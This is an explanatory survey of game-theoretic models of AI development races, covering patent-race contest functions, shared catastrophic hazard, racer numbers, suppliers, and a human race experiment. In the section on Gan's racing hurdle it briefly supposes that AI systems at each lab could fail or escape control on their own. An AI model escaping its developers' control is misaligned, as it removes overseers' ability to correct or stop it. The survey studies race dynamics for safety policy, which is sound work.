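# AI race models with more than two racers and outside suppliers of capital, energy and talent

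## The basic race game and who stands outside it

In an AI race, several developers each try to reach some advanced capability before the others, because whoever leads expects to gain more than those who follow. Economists modelled firms racing for a patent in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Researchers later adapted that work to AI by adding a danger that patent races lack, which is that a developer in a hurry may cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the other racers.

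The AI race has more than two racers, and they get much of what they need, including chips, computing time, electricity and money, from others. The usual model has only two racers, who own everything they need. A *racer* is a lab or state that develops AI and can win the *prize*, which is what the winner gains over the losers. A *supplier* is a third party that provides capital, chips, energy or labour to racers and cannot win the prize itself.

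### Restraint as a game

Game theory describes a situation by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under every combination of strategies. In a race, the players are the racers, and a strategy may be a speed or a budget. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it may be bad for every player.

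Suppose two racers, A and B, can each either restrain themselves (develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up) or race. With made-up payoffs, A's before the comma and B's after it, a *prisoner's dilemma* looks like this:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promises to hold back don't help, since each would gain by breaking them.

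Now swap each racer's two best outcomes, so that restraint on both sides beats a lone sprint. The result is an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt or trust game:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both race, so A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that holding back is rational if its expected payoff, given the probability that the other side also holds back, exceeds that of racing. In the table above, that probability must be more than one half. If the payoff for holding back alone were −2 instead of 1, it would have to be more than four fifths. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is not rational at any probability.

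The difference matters for policy because two racers in an assurance game need reason to trust each other, while two in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty. Repeating the game can partly change the payoffs, because a racer can respond to a sprint by sprinting in a later round, but Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid AI progress would make the game more like a single round.

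Researchers disagree about which payoff table fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A race can also be neither. In the round-by-round payoffs of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each if both skip safety and 1 each if both observe it, so without any risk they gain nothing by cooperating on safety. Mutual safety becomes better for both only once the private risk of losing everything, which builds up through unsafe play, can exceed about 13 percent.

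### Spending to win a prize

The tables allow two choices, but racers also decide how much to put in. A *contest function* is the formula that turns the racers' efforts or arrival dates into chances of winning. Its simplest version is a ratio: a racer who spends x, while all the others together spend Y, wins with probability x/(x + Y). If the prize is worth R, that racer's expected payoff is

R · x/(x + Y) − x.

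One more unit of spending raises the racer's expected winnings by R · Y/(x + Y)². The racer keeps spending until that gain falls to 1, the cost of the unit. With n identical racers, Y equals (n − 1)x and total spending is nx, so the condition becomes R(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1. Each racer therefore spends R(n − 1)/n², and together they spend R(n − 1)/n. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón derives a more general formula that includes this one as a special case.

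For example, if two racers compete for a prize of 100 and each spends 25, each wins half the time and comes out 25 ahead on average. A racer that raised its budget to 30 while its rival stayed at 25 would win about 54.5 percent of the time and come out 24.5 ahead on average. If it cut its budget to 20 instead, it would come out 24.4 ahead. Either change lowers its average gain, so spending 25 each is an equilibrium.

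| Racers | Each spends | All spend together | Each keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25R | 0.50R | 0.25R |
| 3 | 0.22R | 0.67R | 0.11R |
| 5 | 0.16R | 0.80R | 0.04R |
| 10 | 0.09R | 0.90R | 0.01R |

Each racer spends less as the field grows, because its chance of winning shrinks, but the total keeps rising towards the full value of the prize. The spending doesn't even change anyone's odds. Two racers with equal budgets win half the time each, just as they would if both had spent 1. (Money is not the same thing as speed or danger, and fuller models with many racers treat those separately.)

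The ratio formula in this example implies that a third racer reduces the other two's chances of winning by the same proportion, leaving their odds against each other unchanged. This assumption may fail, as Corchón shows with a three-team league in which teams 1 and 2 each win half the time, but team 1 always wins if team 3 is removed. A third AI developer that competes mainly with one of the two leaders could change the leaders' odds against each other in the same way.

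The model also assumes that winning the race brings a prize. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants sometimes do better than pioneers, because they can copy the leader's research and wait for the market and the rules to settle. There may also be no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. If leading is worth little, R is small and every figure in the table shrinks with it.

The ratio is a modelling choice too. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares it with a version in which the odds depend on the difference between efforts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the difference version, with arrival dates in place of efforts. In its illustrative calibration, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

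### The shared hazard

So far a racer can lose only its money. A *shared hazard* is the risk of a catastrophe that harms every racer, whoever causes it. Modellers usually express it as a rate. A hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, gives about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. The racer's payoff then takes roughly the form

(chance that no catastrophe happens) × (chance of winning × R + B),

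where B is what the racer keeps whether it wins or loses. Gan uses a payoff of this form and also discounts later arrival. Speed raises the chance of winning and lowers the chance that there is anything left to win.

A racer that weighs these two effects gets the wrong total for the group, even if it estimates the danger perfectly. Suppose three labs each have 100 at stake, and one of them can speed up in a way that adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. The expected loss is 1 for each lab and 3 for all of them, but the lab that decides counts only its own 1. If speeding up is worth 2 to that lab, it goes ahead. If those 2 come entirely out of its rivals' chances of the prize, the three labs together gain nothing and lose 3. In Gan's model with N equal labs, each lab counts one Nth of the harm that its speed adds. Even if a rule made the labs act as one, they would still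 leave out the harm a catastrophe does to people who own no lab.

Even a very large catastrophe may not make everyone stop if the expected loss is the same whether one side races or both do. Subtracting an expected loss of 2 from both racers in the prisoner's dilemma whenever at least one of them races turns it into an assurance game. Mutual restraint still gives each 3, but a lone racer now gets 2 and its restrained rival −1, and if both race they get 0. If B is already racing, A gets −1 for holding back and 0 for racing. A bears the loss either way, so making it ten times larger would not change A's choice.

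*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its model on this cancellation. The winner takes nearly everything, the loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff equally, and the size of that loss does not affect the decision to delay or deploy. Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when the loss is large enough. In their model, a state that pauses takes full precautions and a state that races accepts a 15 percent risk, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The two results seem to differ because of different assumptions about whether one racer's restraint still lowers the danger while another keeps racing. If a second racer adds as much danger as the first, the expected loss when both race is 4 instead of 2. A then does better by holding back even if B races, with a payoff of −1 rather than −2.

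That condition is more plausible for some hazards than for others. Two labs that each train a dangerous system probably create more risk than one. But if the danger comes from the first such system to appear, no matter who builds it, a racer who drops out may only change which racer causes the harm.

### Labs and states

Labs compete for customers and commercial leadership within a larger race in which states compete for power. Gan models competing labs. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also model labs, as two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. They find that both racing and restraint can be equilibria at intermediate levels of danger, and they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues model two states competing for geopolitical supremacy. They limit the model to two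 because computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated, though they acknowledge that the world has more than two powers.

The number of racers therefore depends on whether the model is about states or labs. The same world may have two leading states and half a dozen leading labs, so the choice of level changes both the game and the remedies. A government can penalise any lab in its territory that sprints, and so get the labs out of a prisoner's dilemma. States have no such authority above them, so an agreement between them has to be one that each prefers to keep.

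The company and country levels also affect each other. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can generally relocate, so strict national rules may lead countries to compete to attract them. A government that slows its own labs also has to consider labs abroad, which Gan's model of a domestic industry leaves out.

### Those who sell to the racers

Suppliers stand outside both races. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace the links among about 9,700 organisations in the AI industry. Far upstream, companies such as Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and ASML design or make chips or the machines that produce them. Cloud companies rent out computing capacity, and venture firms provide money in return for ownership stakes. The suppliers also include power producers, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and researchers, who sell their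 labour and can take it to a rival.

A supplier's payoff has no term for winning. A chip or power company earns its margin on each unit it sells, an investor earns a return on a stake, and a researcher earns pay, sometimes with shares. In the contest table, if everything the racers spend goes to suppliers, adding a third racer raises the suppliers' revenue from 0.50R to 0.67R and lowers what each racer can expect to keep from 0.25R to 0.11R. The suppliers gain from an entry that the racers would pay to prevent, and their revenue doesn't depend on which racer wins. (Revenue is not profit, and a supplier that can set its own price or choose among rivals has other factors to consider.) An investor with a stake in a single lab is the exception, since its return depends on that lab's success.

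A catastrophe would hurt suppliers as well as racers. If we add a chip company with 100 at stake to the earlier example of three labs, the extra percentage point of risk raises the four parties' combined expected loss by 4, but the lab that speeds up still counts only its own loss of 1. The chip company likewise weighs only its own expected loss of 1 against its profit when it decides whether to sell the chips that make the speed-up possible.

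In practice many companies are both suppliers and racers. Cen and colleagues cite Nvidia as an example of a chip supplier and also include it among the 36 model developers they started their search with. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing capacity and develop their own models. When such a company sells to a rival lab, it earns a margin but lowers its own chance of winning the prize, so its payoff has to add the two effects together, whereas a pure supplier has only the margin to consider.

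Searches of the preprint literature found no model that combines several racers, a shared hazard and profit-seeking suppliers, though the parts exist separately. Gan has the racers and the hazard. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) has competing developers, a risk of disaster and changes in the price of computing power, but it examines how the developers respond, not what a seller would want to charge. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) has a profit-seeking seller, a company that bargains with several client firms over the fee for using its AI model. But those clients are ordinary competitors, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot, and they alone bear the costs of unsafe behaviour. In *Power Couple?* (2026), investment in renewable power and the choices of AI developers affect each other, but the harm is carbon emissions.

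Combining these models takes more than adding up their results, because an assumption that is harmless in one model can remove what another model studies. In Gan's calibration, for example, each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. This makes it easier to study how labs choose their speed, but it excludes the possibility that a chip company sells them less.

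## How a further racer changes speed and risk

In the spending contest above, adding a third racer reduces what each racer spends but raises the total. The contest doesn't include time or the risk of catastrophe, so it can't show whether a third racer makes the technology arrive sooner or a catastrophe more likely. Models of patent races include time, and later models of AI races add the risk of catastrophe. In these models, an extra racer usually makes the outcome worse, though for different reasons, and in a few cases makes it better.

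### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, has n identical firms race for one discovery. Each firm pays a lump sum x at the start. The money buys a rate of progress h(x), which is the probability per year that the firm makes the discovery, so a firm with a rate of 0.5 takes two years on average. The first to finish wins a prize worth V, and the others get nothing. If a firm's rivals progress at a combined rate a, the firm wins with probability h/(a + h). This is the ratio contest function again, with rates of progress in place of money. Ignoring discounting, the firm's expected profit is

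V · h/(a + h) − x.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed only the bill. Their firms pay x per year until someone makes the discovery, plus a fixed entry cost that doesn't affect how hard they run. The race lasts 1/(a + h) years on average, so a firm's expected profit before the entry cost is

(V · h − x)/(a + h).

This small change reverses what an extra rival does to each firm's effort. As an illustration, suppose the prize is worth 100 and a firm that spends x progresses at a rate of 0.1√x a year, so that it has to quadruple its spending to double its speed. The equilibria are:

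| Firms | Lump sum: each pays | Lump sum: average wait | Running cost: each pays per year | Running cost: average wait | Running cost: average total bill per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.4 years | 11.1 | 1.5 years | 16.7 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 1.0 years | 16.0 | 0.8 years | 13.3 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 0.7 years | 19.8 | 0.45 years | 8.9 |

An extra rival makes hurrying more valuable to a firm, because a discovery the firm leaves until later may go to somebody else. It also makes the firm more likely to lose, whatever it does. If firms pay a lump sum up front, the loser has already paid in full, so firms respond to the worse odds by spending less. If they pay a running cost, they all stop paying when the race ends. More rivals shorten the race, which reduces the total cost of a given rate of spending, so the incentive to hurry outweighs the worse odds. In the example, an extra 1 of annual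 spending costs a firm about 1.5 over a two-firm race and about 0.8 over a three-firm race.

Either way, a further racer brings the discovery sooner, though in Loury's model this requires a stability condition, that rivals don't cut back too sharply when one firm spends more. "Effort" can mean either the rate of spending or the total spent, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the five-firm race with running costs, each firm spends at nearly twice the rate of a firm in the two-firm race but only about half as much in total, because the race ends so much sooner.

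AI labs pay both lump-sum and running costs. Building its own data centre is close to a lump-sum cost for a lab, while rented computing power, electricity and salaries are running costs that end if the lab drops out. A lab that rents most of what it uses should therefore respond to a new rival more like the firms in Lee and Wilde's model, by speeding up.

In both models, firms spend more than they would if they could act together, because a firm that speeds up gains partly by lowering its rivals' chances of winning. Loury also finds that too many firms can enter. Both effects waste money but are not dangerous in themselves. If safety work needs calendar time, however, an earlier finish is harmful because it leaves less time for that work, and the patent models omit this harm.

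### Racers who fall behind or never start

In the patent models, firms also cannot build a lead over one another. A firm's chance of making the discovery next month depends only on its spending, so a firm that has worked for five years is no closer than one that started yesterday.

Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races in which firms accumulate progress and can fall behind. A follower who can only catch up if the leader stumbles gains little from trying, since the leader can speed up in response. The follower may then slow down or give up, which lets the leader slow down too. If a follower can leapfrog the leader with one breakthrough, both have a reason to keep going. Gan, in whose model labs can't react to one another's progress, acknowledges that visible leads could change the speed of the race.

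Weak racers may not enter at all. Take a contest in which every team pays whether it wins or not, and in which a team that spends x while the others spend Y wins a prize of 100 with probability

q · x/(10 + x + Y).

Suppose each team wants the highest chance of winning it can get without expecting a loss. A team breaks even when total spending reaches 100q − 10, where q is the best chance of winning the team could ever have and 10 represents the difficulty of the problem, so it is possible that nobody wins. This total is 80 for a strong team with q = 0.9 and 60 for a weaker team with q = 0.7. The strong team spends 80, so the weaker team would expect to get back only about 0.77 from the first unit it spent, and it stays out.

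Whether the weaker team enters depends on what the strong team wants. A strong team that wants to win at any price it can afford keeps the weaker team out. If it cared about profit instead and had no rival, it would spend only 20, which would leave room for the weaker team to enter.

The number of racers is partly an outcome of the race. In most models with a shared hazard, the number is fixed in advance and the racers start as equals. But a field of a dozen labs in which nine have no real chance of winning may behave more like a race of three.

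### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can trade safety for speed. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' precautions don't affect the risk.

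A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, the least capable team could catch up with the most capable one by dropping all its precautions while the other kept all of its own. If μ is 5, dropping them would close only a fifth of the gap.

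Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three states of knowledge. In the first, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by s · e, so the expected gain is ε · s · e/μ. But the team would already have won one race in n, and the extra risk of ε in those races lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams make the race less safe because each team wins less often and so has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be.

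If each team knows only its own capability, its safety is c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones.

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as Δ is at least e · s, so the leader can be as safe as Δ/e without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. Adding teams makes the race closer, because the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1).

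With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | μ = 1, nobody knows | μ = 1, teams know their own | μ = 1, everyone knows all | μ = 5, teams know their own | μ = 5, everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

(If μ is 5 and nobody knows anything, the risk is zero for up to ten teams.)

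The race is always safest when racers know no one's capability, including their own. Whether knowing only one's own capability is more dangerous than full knowledge depends on μ and on enmity. In the table, it is more dangerous when μ is 1 and less dangerous when μ is 5.

More teams mean more risk except in the column for μ = 5 where teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams gamble there, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. This exception is a poor argument for breaking up labs. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a breakup would reduce risk only in very specific situations, and that the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other.

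The gap between winning and losing can matter more than the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race model a promise by every developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. The promise makes losing less bad, which has exactly the same effect as lowering enmity. If developers pledge half the prize and value the donations as much as their own profits, enmity halves. With public capabilities, maximum enmity and μ equal to 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams and 75 percent for three. The pledge would lower the three-team risk to 53 percent, well below the 67 percent for two teams without it.

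### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Unlike the teams in that model, the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) have limited resources, which they divide between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

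They then hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. This *fragmentation* shifts resources from safety to speed, and raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. A likely reason, as in the no-knowledge case above, is that a firm with many rivals will probably not be the one to reach AGI, so most of its safety spending would protect a system it never builds.

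Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms still race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain.

An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe costs every firm 300 whether it raced or not, and the risk is 24 percent with five firms and 26 percent with six. With five firms, the winner expects 0.76 × 100 − 0.24 × 300 = 4. With six, it expects 74 − 78 = −4, so even the winner would be better off if AGI never arrived. But a firm can't prevent AGI by leaving. If one of the six drops out, the risk returns to 24 percent and that firm expects −72, whereas if it stays, it has one chance in six of the prize and expects about −66. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago's public policy school that since a catastrophe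 would hit firms outside the race too, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

The cutoff also matters for policy, because it is where extra resources per firm switch from lowering the risk to raising it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar zone, the "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a net loss. In that model, the size of the catastrophe pushes firms into the region. The loss from the catastrophe cancels out of each firm's decision, so a larger loss means that firms expect a net loss in more races, but it doesn't stop any of those races.

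Firms in this position might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule that binds everyone would relieve the pressure on each of them to cut safety. Bueno de Mesquita makes this argument about AI companies, according to UChicago Harris.

### The racing hurdle

In Gan's model, a fourth lab adds its own computing power to the race, and the other labs keep theirs. Each lab chooses what share x of its computing power goes to capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. The race covers the "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A larger x gets a lab to the end of this period sooner, but it leaves safety researchers less time to learn how to make the later, more dangerous steps safer.

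The danger is a cumulative hazard H(x), which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). Let V(x) be the reduction in H if a lab slows down enough to arrive one month later. The *racing hurdle* is the smallest V at which a lab accepts the extra month. It follows from comparing what a lab loses and gains by arriving one month sooner.

The loss comes from the hazard. In the baseline version, each of N labs contributes 1/N of the industry's hazard, so if one lab arrives a month sooner, the hazard everyone faces rises by V/N.

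A lab gains r, the monthly discount rate, from getting its payoff a month earlier. It also becomes more likely to win. A month's lead multiplies its odds against each rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. If its chance of winning was p, the lead adds about κ · p(1 − p). When the labs are level, p is 1/N, so the increase is κ(N − 1)/N². The prize is worth Π, and each lab also keeps a value B if there is no catastrophe, so a lab expects Π/N + B. As a proportion of that total, the gain from the better chance of winning is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

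A lab stops speeding up when the loss equals the gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule for all labs, the hurdle would be only r, because the rule would include the whole hazard and no lab could gain on another.

An added lab raises both parts of the racing hurdle. Each lab now counts a smaller share of the hazard its speed creates, and there is one more rival to take the prize from. The prize's share π does fall, but more slowly than N − 1 rises. If V is larger at higher speeds, as it is in the baseline calibration, a higher hurdle means faster research. With r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 7.5 percent and a prize three times as large as B, the results are:

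| Labs | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With a hurdle of 8.3 percent, racing labs would turn down a month's delay unless it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If all three labs delayed together, a reduction of that size would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

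These numbers are illustrative, and only the rows for two and four labs are results of the model, while the row for three labs is an input. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and picks κ so that three labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. Research can't exceed 95 percent of computing power because 5 percent always goes to safety. Four labs reach that limit, so the fourth adds just 6 percentage points and a fifth makes no difference.

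Most of the effect comes from the contest. If arriving early did not improve a lab's chance of winning the prize, the hurdle would be Nr, and a third lab would raise it only from 0.5 to 0.75 percent. Three labs would then put 0.33 percent of their computing power into research and face a 12 percent risk. How much the contest must contribute to make three labs choose a given research share depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk at full speed is 75 percent, the contest must contribute 7.5 percentage points a month, but if the risk is 25 percent, about 1 point is enough to produce the same share.

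The baseline has one odd feature. At a given research share, the industry is equally dangerous with two labs or ten, because Gan divides a fixed hazard among them. This is useful for isolating incentives, but if each lab's systems can fail or escape control on their own, a fourth lab is a fourth source of danger. Gan therefore also solves a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the three-lab total. The hurdle becomes

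V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

This comes to 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. A lab now counts the same share of its own hazard however many rivals it has, and beyond three labs the fall in π outweighs the effect of the extra rival. Each lab therefore puts a little less into research when a fourth joins.

Total risk still rises with a fourth lab, because the extra source of danger outweighs the slowdown. Gan's other results imply that at a hurdle of 8.0 percent the labs would choose a research share between 25 and 50 percent. Four labs would face a total risk of 76 percent at a 25 percent share and 84 percent at a 50 percent share, both above the 75 percent for three labs. Gan finds that total risk rises with each added lab from one to five. This result comes from calibrated cases and is not a theorem, so with other numbers the slowdown might outweigh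 the extra source of danger.

### Teams that imitate success

In the models so far, racers work out their best choice from the payoffs. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which teams copy whichever strategy has been earning the highest payoff. Teams race against each other in groups of N, drawn from a population of 100. Safe teams take precautions, which reduce their payoff, and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams skip the precautions and move at a higher speed s, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything.

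When the final prize is large and near, it far outweighs all other income. If all teams are safe, they share the prize equally. If all are unsafe, they also share it equally and get it s times as fast, but lose it with probability p. Safety is therefore better for the teams as a group if p is more than 1 − 1/s. This threshold is 33 percent for s = 1.5 and doesn't depend on the number of teams.

The number does matter for whether imitation leads them there. One unsafe team is enough to beat any number of safe ones, so a safe team gets part of the prize only if everyone in its group is safe. Safe behaviour has the advantage only when

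p > 1 − 1/(N · H_N · s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With s = 1.5, this threshold is 78 percent for two teams, 88 percent for three and 94 percent for five. When the risk is between 33 percent and the threshold, the teams would do better if all were safe, but copying successful teams leads them to be unsafe. Each extra team widens this range, and with very many teams it covers nearly any risk above 33 percent.

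In this basic version, the setback harms only the unsafe team, unlike a shared hazard. But Han and colleagues find the same thresholds when the setback also wipes out the safe teams' earnings, because a safe team that is losing a short race to an unsafe one has few earnings to lose.

An extra team has a different effect if the final prize is far off, because teams then live mainly on the income from each round. They divide this income among themselves, but each pays for its own precautions. If the income per round is 6, precautions cost 1 and nobody monitors the teams, two teams earn more when both are safe than when both are unsafe only if p exceeds 33 percent. With five teams, the threshold rises to 83 percent. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race, but they measure welfare as the teams' average payoff, which leaves out harm to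 anyone else.

### What makes another racer dangerous

Suppose a fourth lab is two years behind and has no real chance of winning. If the danger comes only from the first system to cross some threshold, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the fourth lab changes the risk only if the leaders speed up in response, and they have little reason to speed up for a lab that can't catch them. But if every lab's systems are dangerous in themselves, the fourth lab adds to the risk even though it will lose.

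The effect of a further racer also depends on where its resources come from. A government can turn three labs into two by merging two of them or by closing one. A merger keeps the industry's total computing power the same, while closing a lab removes that lab's share. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the first kind of change by dividing a fixed pool among fewer or more firms. Gan's two-lab industry never had the third lab's computing power, so the fall from 75 to 53 percent isn't a forecast of what a merger would do.

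These newcomers all want the prize as much as the incumbents do. A racer with other aims can lower the risk, so the number of racers alone does not determine it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public project improves welfare in some circumstances, because it offers a safer route to AGI and leads private firms to be more careful.

Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. The hurdle would then fall to r for any number of labs. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how capable the other teams are without sharing their capabilities has the opposite effect, because a team then knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Real publication falls between these two cases, since labs release findings late and withhold some, which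 restores part of the lead.

Models in which more racers mean more danger generally assume that nobody can learn from a mistake. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) instead models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that isn't. The first to deploy gets a larger share of the market, which can start a race to the bottom, especially if the two systems are so similar that probably both are safe or both are unsafe. But similarity also lets each firm learn about its own system by watching the other's. If testing is unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to deploy first. The second racer then makes the firms too cautious, in that fewer deploy than would maximise their joint profit. This can happen only if the firms can survive and reverse the first failure.

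## What people and language models do in race experiments

The models so far assume that racers either work out their best choice or copy whoever earns the most. Two experiments published in 2026 tested what people and language models choose in the same simplified race. The race comes from the imitation model of Han and colleagues. Han also co-authored both experiments, so the three works are not independent.

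### The rules and what theory predicts

Two players each run a company that is developing a technology. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The companies also share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and a Safe company pays 1 for its precautions. A player therefore earns this much per round:

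| | Opponent Safe | Opponent Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The player with the most progress at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two players split it if they tie.

Each Unsafe choice raises a player's own risk of a setback. A player who always chose Unsafe faces the maximum risk, which the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time faces half of it. Only a player who wins or ties can have a setback, which wipes out the prize and everything the player earned during the rounds. A loser keeps its earnings from the rounds no matter how often it chose Unsafe.

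For players who never change their choice, the rules give these average totals:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the race is an assurance game, so the better choice depends on how likely the opponent is to play Safe. Safe is better only if that likelihood is at least 68 percent in the 60 percent race, or at least 3 percent in the 90 percent race.

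*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also adds two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Always playing Safe is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels, because a single Unsafe move beats it. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent risk and raises the player's expected total from 59 to about 99.

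At 10 and 60 percent, the equilibrium strategies open with Unsafe, and two players who use them stay Unsafe throughout. At 90 percent, in the only equilibrium, both players open with Safe and then copy each other, so nobody plays Unsafe. This works partly because the loser doesn't face the setback. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a player who opens with Safe and then copies stays half a step behind and collects 16.6 on average, compared with 6.8 for playing Unsafe from the start.

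### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 of them completed the experiment. Participants had to pass a comprehension test before they played one race against another participant. The prize of 100 was worth £2, on top of a fixed payment of £2.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses: people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and their risk preferences, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

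The rate was 64 percent in the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added after seeing that people weren't playing as their original model predicted. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk. South Africans made up 69 percent of the participants in the 10 percent treatment, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. It's therefore unclear whether the level of risk affected people's choices.

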